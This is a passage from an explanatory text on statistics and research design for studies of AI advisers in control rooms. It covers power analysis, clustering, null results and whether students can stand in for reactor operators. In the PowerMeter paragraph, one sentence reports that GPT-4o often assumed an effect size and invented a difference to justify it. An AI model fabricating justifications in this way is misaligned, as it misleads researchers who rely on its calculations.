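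Critics of Brunswik have long argued that sampling situations is impractical, and his own followers' studies tend to support them. Dhami and colleagues examined 42 studies in this tradition that used hypothetical cases. In 79% of them, researchers combined the features of the cases mechanically, which removes the natural links between features and can produce cases that never occur. Only three studies kept the combinations representative. Hammond expected recordings to make sampling easier, since researchers can replay a weather forecaster's radar images or an aircraft's instrument data. A plant that stores its alarm logs could supply real cases in the same way.

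Deciding what to sample from is a harder problem, especially in safety-critical work, because a random sample of a control room's alarms would probably contain no emergencies. Researchers can oversample rare cases and then apply the reweighting formula to cases instead of people. Suppose the adviser raises correct diagnoses by 5 points when it is right and lowers them by 40 when it is wrong. If the advice is wrong in a quarter of the study's cases, the average effect is a loss of 6.25 points. If it is wrong in one case in a thousand, the same two effects give an average gain of almost 5 points. This calculation assumes that people respond to an error in the same way however rare errors are. They probably don't, because someone who has just seen several wrong suggestions has good reason to check the next one. When errors are rare, the loss from each one could well be larger than 40 points.

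In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni restated Brunswik's complaint in statistical terms. Standard analyses in psychology treat participants as a sample from a larger population and allow for the resulting uncertainty. Few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although authors clearly mean to generalise over those too. Yarkoni argues that this leads to a high rate of false positives and to conclusions much broader than the statistics support. Repeating an experiment with the same materials does not solve the problem. *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited*, by Jahn, recounts Yarkoni's example of a replication which confirmed that people who describe a culprit's appearance become worse at recognising that person later. Yarkoni objects that even a successful replication does not show that the effect holds for other stimuli and testing locations.

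The psychologist Daniel Lakens, who reviewed the article, replied that this misdescribes what experimenters do. They start with a general law rather than inferring one from their participants, then derive a prediction and test it, so a successful test corroborates a hypothesis they already had. Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, answers that a successful prediction supports a theory only if the result would have been unlikely if the theory were false. Often the result could easily have occurred anyway, because the materials in the two conditions may differ in some irrelevant way, or participants may have misread the instructions.

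Yarkoni has the stronger argument when a prediction succeeds, because proposing a hypothesis early does not rule out other explanations. Lakens's view of science fits failed predictions better, such as the prediction that AI explanations would improve decisions.

Yarkoni's argument applies especially strongly to AI. The student study has sixty participants and forty alarms, but only one adviser and one laboratory. Its statistics might support a claim about how students respond to this adviser on alarms like these, but a claim about "AI advice" would generalise from one AI system to others.

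## How many participants, crews and cases are enough

Sixty students may be plenty for some questions about the alarm adviser but far too few for others. Before recruiting, researchers can check with a power analysis, which calculates how likely a planned study is to detect an effect of a given size.

### What determines power

A study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. It falls when people's scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to the AI, or when researchers insist on a lower error rate, the probability of reporting a difference when none exists. Most researchers accept an error rate of 5% and aim for 80% power, a balance that *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) traces to the statistician Jacob Cohen. Safety studies need not adopt this balance. At 80% power, one study in five misses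 a real effect, and a plant may want a better chance of noticing that its AI adviser does harm.

Cohen's d combines the effect and the variability in one number: the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation of students' scores is 12 points out of 100, an adviser that adds 6 points has a d of 0.5. For two separate groups and the usual targets, a good approximation is:

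**people per group = 16 ÷ d²**

A d of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, or 128 in all. An effect half as large requires four times as many. With thirty students in each group, as in the alarm experiment, Bartlett and colleagues' power curve gives about 47.5% power to detect a d of 0.5, so the experiment would miss an effect of that size slightly more than half the time.

| Design | Smallest effect detected with 80% power | Smallest estimate that reaches significance |
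|---|---|---|
| 394 people per group | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 64 people per group | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 30 people per group | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 12 people per group | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| 8 crews, each tested under both conditions | 1.2 (paired) | 0.84 (paired) |

With 12 students per group, the adviser would have to add about 14 points before the experiment could detect it reliably.

The figures for crews use a different measure of effect size. Each crew works both with and without the adviser, and researchers divide the average difference between its two scores by the standard deviation of those differences. Because each crew is compared with itself, lasting differences between crews cancel out. How much this helps depends on how closely the two scores correlate. At a correlation of 0.5, a paired effect of 1.2 equals an ordinary d of 1.2, and eight crews can detect an effect that would take 24 if each crew worked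 in only one condition. At a correlation of 0.8, eight crews can detect an ordinary d of about 0.75, which is still large by most standards.

A stricter error rate lowers a study's power. With two groups of 20 and a d of 0.8, power is 69% at a 5% error rate but only 44% at 1% (Baguley, 2004, *Understanding statistical power in the context of applied research*). Researchers can also loosen the error rate by accident, because human–AI studies often measure speed, accuracy, workload, trust and situation awareness all at once. If they test five unrelated measures at 5% each and the AI affects none of them, they have a 23% chance of at least one significant result. Naming one main outcome in advance avoids this.

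### Choosing the effect to plan for

A power analysis is only as reliable as the effect size the researcher assumes. Many researchers use Cohen's labels, which call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), which tested whether a mouse works better for people who believe that AI is adapting it, assumed a medium effect and so needed 28 students. The paper justified this assumption by saying that little comparable research existed. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) assumed a small effect that depended on three factors at once, and simulations showed that it needed 340 participants. The assumed effects explain only part of the difference in sample size, because the first experiment tested everyone repeatedly and the second compared four separate groups. But one of the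 first experiment's main findings is a null result, and a sample of 28 could easily have missed an effect below medium size.

The second experiment also shows why researchers should recruit more people than the calculation requires. It excluded 209 of 551 people, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the 196 who failed at least one check were in the group without AI support. Such large and uneven exclusions threaten internal validity as well as power, because random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are comparable.

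Baguley thinks that applied researchers should start from the difference that would matter in practice. In his example, a researcher decides that a 6 km/h error in judging a vehicle's speed matters for road safety. With a standard deviation of 16 km/h, d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) is 0.375. If the researcher accepts a 10% false-positive rate and wants 90% power, the study needs about 120 people per group. Working in real units also makes it easier to see when two studies have found the same effect. Two studies that both find a saving of 23.4 seconds would report a d of 0.39 and 0.46 if their standard deviations were 59.7 and 51.2 seconds, and less accurate timing alone could cause that difference.

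Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, object that the smallest important effect may be larger than the true one, so a study planned around it can be too small. They also distrust estimates from pilot studies and single papers, which tend to be too high, and would rather take a plausible effect size from the wider literature. For a safety decision, Baguley's starting point, the smallest important effect, seems better. A plant doesn't need to detect an effect too small to matter, provided that nobody later reads a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Gelman and Carlin are right about pilots, though, and any small study with a striking result tends to overestimate the effect for the same reason.

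### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose the adviser's true effect is a d of 0.3 and researchers test 12 people with it and 12 without. An estimate must exceed about 0.85 to be significant, so an accurate estimate would not be significant and any significant one would be at least 2.8 times the true effect. Power is only about 11%. If many laboratories ran this experiment and published only their significant results, the adviser would appear much more effective than it is.

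Gelman and Carlin's exaggeration ratio is the average factor by which statistically significant results overestimate the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is 1.12, which is harmless, but it becomes a problem below about 50%. When power is below 10%, a significant result also has an appreciable chance of having the wrong sign. In *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis*, Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2019) give an example with 33 people per group and a true d of 0.2. Power is 13%, significant estimates are about three times too large on average, and 2% of them have the wrong sign.

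Such low power is common outside psychology too. The randomised trials examined in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) had a median power of 0.13, which implies that a typical trial exaggerates the effect 2.9-fold when it reaches significance. Confidence intervals are also affected. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that when power is below 50%, 95% intervals for significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

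Even a large sample can be too small to measure a tiny effect reliably. Gelman and Carlin reexamine a survey of 2,972 people in which attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Other research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well below 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, a statistically significant result from this survey would exaggerate it 25-fold on average and have about a 40% chance of being in the wrong direction.

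Low power also makes a larger share of significant findings false. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) write in *Small, Medium, Large?* that underpowered studies increase the likelihood of false positives. This is true only of the significant results taken together, because each test's false-positive rate stays at 5%. If researchers tested 100 AI features and 20 of them worked, studies with 80% power would find about 16 real effects and 4 false ones. Studies with 11% power would find about 2 real effects and the same 4 false ones, so roughly two-thirds of the significant findings would be wrong.

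Statisticians disagree about whether researchers should calculate exaggeration ratios routinely. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, would rather teach the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that can reach significance in a given study. Gelman, in a reply printed with the post, still recommends the calculations for general use, though he says he seldom needs them himself because he rarely selects results by significance. Both accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates. The critical effect size is easier to use when judging a published study because it requires no guess about the true effect. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends it particularly for studies without a power analysis. If a paper with 12 people per group reports a significant benefit, a reader can look up the critical effect size, 0.85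 standard deviations, and ask whether an effect that large is believable.

### Repeated trials are not extra people

Control room studies often have few crews but many trials. Suppose researchers give four crews the adviser and four crews none, and every crew works through 12 scenarios. The spreadsheet has 96 rows, but a crew that communicates badly will probably do so in all 12 of its rows. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between crews. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* both correct for it with the design effect:

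**design effect = 1 + (trials per crew − 1) × ICC**

With an ICC of 0.3, the design effect for eight crews doing 12 scenarios each is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so their 96 trials are equivalent to 96 ÷ 4.3, or about 22, independent observations. Giving each crew 24 scenarios would double the trials to 192 but raise the equivalent to only about 24. Sixteen crews doing 12 scenarios each would also produce 192 trials, equivalent to about 45 independent observations. At this correlation, eight crews can never provide more than about 27 independent observations, however many scenarios they complete.

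Researchers usually have to guess the ICC. Eight crews are too few to estimate it accurately from the study's own data. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, but those describe different students who share a class, and repeated trials by the same crew could well be more alike. With an ICC of 0.05, the 96 trials would be worth 62 observations. Because the ICC is uncertain, researchers should show their results for several values.

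This correction applies when researchers assign each whole crew to one condition. If every crew works under both conditions, its general strengths and weaknesses largely cancel out in the comparison. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that such crossover designs have their own design effects. Control room researchers should use a crossover design where they can, although a crew that has already worked with the adviser may behave differently without it.

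When the number of groups is fixed, researchers can start from that number and calculate the smallest effect they could detect. A study of anatomy teaching, *The instructional modality used for contextual vertical integration of anatomy*, had only 33 tutorial groups available. Before collecting data, its researchers calculated that about 396 students would give an effective sample size of 255 after accounting for clustering, enough to detect a d of about 0.45. A utility with a fixed number of crews could do the same calculation before paying for simulator time, to find out whether the study can answer its question.

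### Why cases need sampling too

Adding participants makes a result more precise only for the cases in the study. Suppose the benefit of an AI adviser varies from fault to fault with a standard deviation of 20 points. If researchers test five faults, the choice of faults alone gives the average benefit a standard error of 20 ÷ √5, or about 9 points. Adding a thousand participants would not reduce that error, but testing forty faults would reduce it to about 3 points.

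Ignoring this source of error can produce the false positives that Yarkoni warned about. Suppose researchers show one display with twenty alarms and another with twenty different alarms, and the second set is slightly harder. With few participants, random variation hides the difference. With thousands, the difference becomes significant, and the researchers conclude that the first display is better. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the false-positive rate can approach 100% as participants are added if the analysis treats the cases as the only ones of interest. The remedy is a statistical model that treats both participants and cases as samples. The cases need not be drawn strictly at random, as long as the researchers could have chosen others.

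A scenario in a full-scope simulator may take an hour, and few studies can run forty of them. A team with eight crews and three scenarios may therefore learn more by adding scenarios than by adding a ninth crew. The team can cover more faults in the same number of hours by giving crews different sets of faults, but this makes the analysis harder.

### Rare errors and rare successes

Safety studies often need to show that something hardly ever happens. Suppose operators meet 30 wrong suggestions and reject all of them. The true probability of accepting one, p, may still be well above zero. The chance of seeing no acceptances in n independent trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three:

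**after no misses in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n**

Operators who reject all 30 wrong suggestions in a study might still accept 10% of wrong suggestions in general. To show that they accept fewer than one in a thousand, researchers would need operators to reject 3,000 wrong suggestions in a row. An adviser that is wrong once in a thousand cases would take about three million cases to make that many errors.

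The rule also requires independent trials. If eight crews each reject all 12 wrong suggestions they receive, treating the 96 trials as independent gives a bound of 3%. With the clustering described above, they are equivalent to about 22 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 14%. Some studies expose each participant to only one failure so that it comes as a surprise. This avoids the dependence but gives only one observation per person. If 60 such participants all catch the failure, the bound is 5%.

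Rare successes cause similar difficulties. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 laboratory novices to eight weeks of work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete a core sequence of three tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. But only 5 of 76 people completed the sequence with the internet alone, and 4 of 77 with AI. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

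The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Growing cells, one of the three tasks, was much easier. In the AI group, 53 people managed it, compared with 42 in the other group. For this task, the same 153 participants give a ratio of 1.25, with an interval of roughly 0.97 to 1.60.

The main result is more informative in percentage points. The two completion rates differ by 1.4 points, and the interval runs from roughly 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher, which excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. The trial is therefore decent evidence that these models did not enable a large share of novices to finish. It provides little evidence about whether they doubled a small chance of finishing, which may be the question that matters for a dangerous skill or a fatal error.

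Hong and colleagues also recorded partial progress, which is sensible when few people may finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, but these results are not independent, because the same people pass from one step to the next. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers fitted a model that combined the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which still includes 1, or no benefit.

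### How researchers choose sample sizes

Researchers in human–computer interaction have often chosen sample sizes by custom. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the field's main conference. The most common sample size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30 participants. In-person experiments that tested every participant under all conditions had an average of 17 participants.

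Caine calculates that a two-condition within-subjects experiment with 17 people has a power of only 0.49 to detect a large effect. That figure seems too low. A power of 0.49 corresponds to a paired difference of half a standard deviation, which Cohen classes as medium. For a large effect, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, the power would be about 0.87. Still, a typical experiment had no better than an even chance of detecting a medium effect.

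Few researchers appear to have done a power analysis. Ortloff and colleagues cite a survey of 519 experimental CHI papers in which only 5 used one. In their own earlier review of research on security tools for software developers, they found power analyses in 5 of 54 studies. Twenty of those 54 studies reported enough detail for the reviewers to calculate power. All 20 were too small to detect small effects, and 11 were too small to detect even large ones. Bartlett and colleagues found power analyses in 5 of 68 human–robot experiments, and two of those five analyses were done only after data collection.

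Human factors journals are closer to safety-critical work, but their reporting is not obviously better. Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, checked all articles in the journal *Human Factors* for practices such as explaining the sample size, preregistering the plan and sharing data. Most articles mentioned none. An unexplained sample may still be large enough, but readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose its size beforehand or stopped collecting data when the result looked good. Replication could expose inflated findings, and Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues, in *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, conclude that replication is more common in human factors than in some related fields, but that more independent replications might be valuable.

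Some researchers who try to calculate power get it wrong. In *PowerMeter*, Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026) gave 60 computer science students a description of a study and told them which error rate and power to use. Only 48% of those who used G*Power, the standard free program, entered every setting correctly, compared with 73% with the researchers' own step-by-step tool. ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4o model, got the settings right 97% of the time but often assumed an effect size (d) of 0.5 and then invented a difference to justify it. The students had no project of their own at stake, so practising researchers may do better.

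Nuclear researchers may be unable to recruit as many participants as they need because operators and simulator time are scarce. Idaho National Laboratory, a U.S. government laboratory with a full-scale control room simulator, described this problem in a 2020 poster by Kovesdi, Le Blanc and colleagues, *Data Collection and Analysis Challenges and Mitigation Strategies for Quantitative Human Factors*. The poster also notes that measures such as reaction time vary a great deal. Its worked power analysis, for four groups and five outcome measures, calls for 108 people.

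Operators' skill makes improvements harder to detect. They know their existing control room so well that a new design changes their performance only slightly. They also perform almost perfectly with a mediocre display, which produces a ceiling effect, where scores are too close to the maximum to show an improvement. Suppose crews miss 4 faults in a hundred without the alarm adviser, and the difference between a crew's scores with and without it has a standard deviation of 5 points. A study of eight crews can reliably detect a change of about 6 points, but the adviser can improve scores by at most 4, so even a perfect adviser might appear useless.

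Harder scenarios would leave more room for improvement, but they would no longer represent an ordinary shift. Researchers could also record how quickly crews find each fault, since a crew that finds them all may still find them late. But Kovesdi and colleagues point out that response times are noisy, so some of the benefit of recording them would be lost.

### Reading a null result

A non-significant result may mean that the AI makes no difference or that the study could not have detected one. Suppose eight crews work with and without the adviser and miss, on average, one more fault per hundred with it. As before, the differences between the two conditions have a standard deviation of 5 points. The result is far from significant, and a vendor might claim that the adviser does not affect safety.

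But the confidence interval runs from about 3 fewer misses per hundred to 5 more, and 5 is well above the 2 extra misses that the plant will tolerate. The same check is useful for any disputed null result, including one about automation in nuclear control rooms.

An equivalence test makes the check formal. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would count as negligible, then test whether they can rule out a larger one in either direction. At a 5% error rate, they succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the limits. Here it runs from about 2.4 fewer misses to 4.4 more, so the test fails against a limit of 2. When only harm matters, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, which checks that side alone. With these figures, they would need about 40 crews for an 80% chance of passing if the adviser truly makes no difference. McKay and colleagues (2023),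 in *Low prevalence of a priori power analyses in motor behavior research*, note that many researchers and journals may prefer 90% or 95% power, meaning a false-negative rate of 10% or 5% instead of the conventional 20%. That would require more crews.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In this example, the result is about 11 times as probable if the adviser makes no difference as it is if the adviser adds 5 misses per hundred, so the data favour no difference over that alternative. But the result is equally probable under no difference and under 2 extra misses per hundred, so the Bayes factor for that comparison is 1 and the data favour neither. A paper that reports a Bayes factor "for the null" must therefore say which alternative it used. Gelman, in his reply to Lakens, says he rarely uses Bayes factors because he is seldom interested in how far data depart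 from a null hypothesis. A plant manager is in much the same position, since the decision depends on how many extra misses are plausible, which an interval shows directly.

Statistical software often also reports "observed power", which treats the study's own estimate as the true effect. Baguley calls this fundamentally flawed. Observed power only restates the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives observed power of about 50%, and a higher p-value gives less, so authors can blame every null result on a small sample. Hong and colleagues also calculated power after their trial, but they chose the effects themselves. Using the low success rate they had seen in the internet group, they found that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

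*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports a better-supported null result. It tested whether people prefer language models that researchers have modified to infer users' thoughts and intentions better. The power analysis called for 37 people in one group and 30 in the other. Each group had 50, and neither showed a strong, consistent preference. The paper concludes that any differences are probably subtle, which is reasonable given that plan, although an interval estimate would have shown how subtle. It also relies on a common but weak defense of its sample size, that it is larger than most at CHI. Caine, whose survey it cites, warned against relying on such comparisons alone, because a sample can be larger than most and still too small for the question.

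### When a small expert study is still worth running

No fixed number of participants separates a valid study from an invalid one. Caine calls the belief in such a cut-off the threshold myth and argues that each extra participant adds some value, with diminishing returns. Reviewers can fairly object that a sample is too small to detect a particular effect, but the objection means little if they have no effect in mind.

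Eight crews are often enough to find serious design faults. If a confusing display would mislead 30% of crews, the chance that it misleads at least one of eight is 94%. For a problem that affects 5% of crews, the chance of seeing it is only 34%, so eight crews without a failure are weak evidence that the problem is absent. Even one licensed crew that follows a wrong suggestion when a gauge plainly contradicts it is enough to disprove the claim that training prevents this error.

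If a plant has only eight crews and the study concerns only those crews, testing all eight eliminates sampling error from the choice of crews. The researchers still have to allow for the choice of scenarios and for chance variation in the crews' performance, and their result will become less relevant as staff leave.

Researchers can also get more information from the crews they have. Baguley recommends measuring more accurately, testing each person under both conditions, and testing a specific comparison rather than looking for any difference. He also warns against turning continuous measurements into categories. A team that records only whether a crew found the fault within five minutes loses the difference between a crew that took one minute and a crew that took four. Starting with a stronger contrast also helps, for example by comparing the full adviser with no adviser before testing two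 versions of its wording.

Bartlett and colleagues accept underpowered studies of people who are hard to recruit, provided that the researchers report the power, explain why they could not get more participants and word their conclusions accordingly. They also raise the ethical objection that participants give their time to a study that may produce no useful knowledge. This objection is stronger in a control room, where crews also give up training time. A study with eight crews is easy to justify when it looks for design faults or a very large effect, but hard to justify as a way to certify that an adviser does no harm.

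## Whether students and other stand-ins can replace working operators

Most human–AI experiments test students or online workers, so anyone who applies the results to a control room assumes that operators would respond to the AI the same way. Whether they would depends on what operators bring to the task that stand-ins lack.

### How expertise can change an effect

Operators know the process behind the gauges. If the alarm adviser's suggested cause is a leaking pipe, an operator can work out which other readings the leak should have changed and check them, while a student can only compare the suggestion with what is already on the screen. Operators may therefore catch more wrong suggestions, though they may also reject a correct one because it doesn't fit their own theory of the fault.

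When they are busy, working operators can postpone a routine check or ask a colleague to watch a gauge. An AI adviser that saves a student thirty seconds on every alarm may therefore save a crew no time on the alarms they would have put off anyway.

Familiarity with failures can help or hurt. Someone who has seen the same sensor stick five times will recognise the sixth case at once, but may also dismiss a correct reading. A newcomer doesn't expect the sensor to stick and might believe whatever it shows.

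A wrong decision at work can damage the plant or end an operator's career, so operators also have a reason to check advice that a student would accept without question. Recruiting operators for a study restores only part of this motivation, because a mistake in a research simulator has few consequences for them.

Expertise can change which design is better. *Differences Between Hard Panel and Glass Top Simulator Ergonomics, Workload, and Usability* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) cites medical research in which inexperienced doctors benefited more from simulators with less realistic graphics, because realistic graphics distracted them from the underlying concepts. A designer who tested only beginners would have learned little about what suits specialists.

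### The Human Performance Test Facility

The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility is the most sustained attempt to show that students can stand in for reactor operators. The programme began in 2012 and follows a principle its researchers call "equal but different". The student's environment differs from a control room, but researchers adjust it until the student experiences the same type of workload as an operator and a comparable amount of it.

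Hughes and colleagues chose tasks using a well-known scheme that divides human behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, such as turning a switch. Rule-based behaviour follows a known instruction, such as "if the valve is open, close it". Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of the system when no rule fits. Students can learn the first two in an afternoon, so the experiments used only the three simple tasks described earlier. These were checking (confirming once that an instrument is in the required state), detection (watching a gauge continuously for changes) and response implementation (moving a control as instructed).

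The programme has since tested several groups, none of them a working control room crew.

| Participants | Simulator | Work | Who led the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | Simplified panels, on a desktop computer (81) or touchscreens (71) | The three tasks, in blocks | Researcher |
| 18 former operators, in 9 crews | Touchscreens showing the original panels | The three tasks, in blocks | Researcher |
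| 30 former operators, in 15 crews | Full-scope, with hard-wired panels | The three tasks, in the order of an emergency procedure | Researcher |
| 6 NRC instructors, in 2 crews | Full-scope with hard-wired panels, then a touchscreen copy | Two simulated accidents | A member of the crew |

The students came from the University of Central Florida. The larger of the two panels originally had 197 instruments and controls, and the researchers reduced that number while keeping roughly the same proportions of gauges and switches. Training took two hours and covered the crew's formal way of speaking, finding things on the panels, and following a procedure. Students had two attempts to score at least 80% on each part, and only four of the 156 recruits failed. The detection task was much busier than ordinary monitoring because the gauge changed twelve times a minute for five minutes.

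In *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (2023), Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues tested 48 former operators from commercial plants and the nuclear navy, with an average age of 52. They used a full-scope simulator from a decommissioned plant, housed in the NRC's training centre. Crews faced a loss of all alternating-current power and worked through 69 steps in about an hour. A researcher who had once held a licence played the senior operator and told the two participants what to do at each step.

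The researchers made the crews comparable by preventing them from taking different courses of action during the emergency. They had a backup procedure in case a crew departed from the planned steps, but never needed it. Choosing a course of action is one of the main things an expert does, so the design also removed much of the difference between experts and novices that it was supposed to test.

### Where students and former operators agreed

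The results for students and former operators agreed most clearly that detection was the hardest task. Students rated its workload at an average of 38.8 out of 100 on the NASA Task Load Index, against about 34 for each of the other tasks. Former operators also rated detection the most demanding overall. In both groups, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which tends to rise with mental effort, was highest during detection, and participants asked the senior operator to repeat instructions more often. Because the people, panels and procedures all differed between the groups, this agreement is fairly good evidence that the continuous monitoring involved in detection is hard for almost anyone.

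One exception was in the full-scope simulator, where one of the two operators in each crew had only one detection step out of 39, and the people in that role did not rate detection as the hardest task. The students also contradicted themselves, because checking came out highest when they rated their workload on a five-point scale during the tasks.

The difference in how the two groups spoke is more revealing. Crews are supposed to confirm each instruction in a fixed exchange. Students completed 83% to 91% of these exchanges correctly, depending on the task, while former operators completed 57% to 67%. Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues observed that the former operators often skipped an acknowledgement or confirmation, particularly when a step did not involve moving a control, but still carried out their tasks with few errors. The students had just passed a test on the full exchange.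 Their higher scores don't show that they communicated better, because the score measures adherence to the protocol, which is a poor measure of whether experienced people understood each other.

This was also the only performance measure from the full-scope simulator, which could not easily record what operators did with the controls. The programme's data therefore cannot show whether former operators using that simulator made the same errors as students, or how often.

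### Testing "equal but different"

In *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) tested the principle directly by comparing the workload of the 71 students who used touchscreens with that of the 18 former operators who used touchscreens and the 30 who used the full-scope simulator. The students and the former operators who used touchscreens did not differ significantly on the NASA questionnaire or on heart, brain-wave or blood-flow measures. Lin and colleagues concluded that the principle was valid and that students can help identify human factors problems.

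With only 18 people in one group, these null results are weak evidence of equality. Even if the two averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about half a standard deviation either way. The former operators' frustration ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, so the interval would have allowed a true difference of up to about 10 points. By comparison, the students' ratings of the hardest and easiest tasks differed by less than 5 points. An equivalence test with a limit set in advance would have been the right method, but this sample could have shown equivalence only within a wide limit.

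Some differences were significant despite the small sample. In a second questionnaire, on which mental processes the work required, the former operators on touchscreens gave lower ratings than the students for judging positions, quantities and timing. Lin and colleagues give these differences less weight because the groups were similar on short-term memory and several other spatial processes, which they consider more important in a control room. A reader who thinks operators need to judge quantities and timing could reach the opposite conclusion.

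Workload also differed between the two groups of former operators. Lin and colleagues classed overall workload as high for 12 of the 30 people in the full-scope simulator but for 1 of the 18 on touchscreens. The groups also differed in age, procedure and when they filled in the questionnaire, so the simulator may not fully explain the gap. Still, the students most closely resembled the former operators who also worked outside the full-scope simulator, so using students may have affected the results less than changing the simulator did.

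Lin and colleagues add that students may represent the operators of future plants, since nobody is yet an expert in technology that doesn't exist and younger operators may feel differently about it. This argument has some merit for touchscreens but is less persuasive for an AI that diagnoses faults, because future operators will presumably still train for years on how a reactor behaves. Students resemble them in age and familiarity with screens but lack the knowledge they would use to check the AI.

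### Do people underestimate their workload?

Dickerson and Hughes Green (2025), in *Touchscreen Ergonomic Considerations*, reanalysed some of the same data and found another apparent similarity. They report that both students and former operators rated their workload lower than physiological measures implied. If so, a questionnaire would be an unreliable measure of workload for either group.

The student data only partly support this. In a questionnaire, students rated their workload lower on the touchscreens (30.9) than on the desktop computer (40.5). Their brain oxygen suggested the opposite, rising above its resting level on the touchscreens and falling below it on the desktop. But heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as workload rises, was higher on the touchscreens, consistent with the students' ratings. Touchscreen users also stood and moved sideways along the screens while desktop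 users sat, and posture alone can affect the heart and circulation.

The evidence from former operators is harder to interpret. Dickerson and Hughes Green report higher brain oxygen on touchscreens than in the full-scope simulator, with a significant difference during detection, but Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues had found no difference between the simulators on that measure. The reanalysis also contradicts itself, since one passage describes the hard-wired panels as more demanding by objective measures and another describes the touchscreens that way. The 2026 volume repeats the general claim but cites heart-rate variability as evidence, although the students' heart data had shown the opposite.

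Self-ratings and physiological measures can disagree. But anyone who says people "underestimate" their workload is assuming that blood oxygen measures it correctly and the questionnaire does not. That assumption is hard to defend when two physiological measures disagree with each other.

### Similar workload, different decisions

Even if much better evidence showed that students and operators gave identical workload ratings on every scale, the two groups could still decide differently. Suppose both rate the alarm task at 40 out of 100. The students struggle to find the right gauges, and they accept 70% of the AI adviser's wrong suggestions because they cannot check them. The operators find the gauges easily but work hard to choose between two plausible faults, and they accept 20%. "Equal but different" would count this experiment as a success, yet the students' result would not predict how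 much operators rely on the AI.

In the student experiment, touchscreen users reported less work than desktop users but missed more of the gauge changes (43% versus 28%). The researchers tested the two groups at different times, so the touchscreen may not be the only cause. Since the group that reported less work did not perform better, reported workload is weak evidence that students and operators would make the same choices.

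The January 2026 volume describes sessions in which experts had more to decide. Dickerson and colleagues put six NRC instructors through two simulated accidents, with an instructor playing the supervisor in each crew. In one accident, a leaking steam generator tube ruptured and the reactor failed to shut down automatically. The crews did not know what would go wrong in their first sessions, and the researchers allowed for someone starting the diagnosis with an unexpected procedure. Each crew used the hard-wired simulator first and repeated the same accidents the next day on a three-quarter-size touchscreen copy.

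The instructors strongly preferred the hard-wired panels, rating them 77 out of 100 for usability and the touchscreens only 41. The average across all kinds of systems is about 68. In the first accident, frustration rose from about 10 points on the hard-wired panels to 45 on the touchscreens, even though the crews had already been through each accident once. Mental demand hardly changed. Six people with more practice on the hard-wired panels are too few for a precise estimate, but the former operators in the earlier study also reported more frustration with touchscreens.

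Students could not have supplied this finding because they had never used a hard-wired panel and so had no habits for a touchscreen to disrupt. Experts also had a better chance of making sense of the simulator's faults. A virtual button stuck after an instructor released it, and the resulting runaway change in water level shut down the simulated plant. Displays sometimes froze while the simulated accident continued, and two of the four steam generators had the same label. Even the instructors did not immediately notice the stuck button or the frozen displays, and a student who knows the controls only as arbitrary codes has little reason to find any of these faults strange.

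The 2026 volume doesn't settle whether students decide as experts do, because it had no student group and Dickerson and colleagues left the data on actions and eye movements to a later volume. So the NRC programme has compared students with experts on workload and formal communication, but has not published a comparison of their diagnoses.

### Students and operators in the Rancor microworld

The Rancor microworld allows a closer comparison because students and operators can run the same simplified plant. In one comparison, the accuracy of 16 students approached that of operators over four trials.

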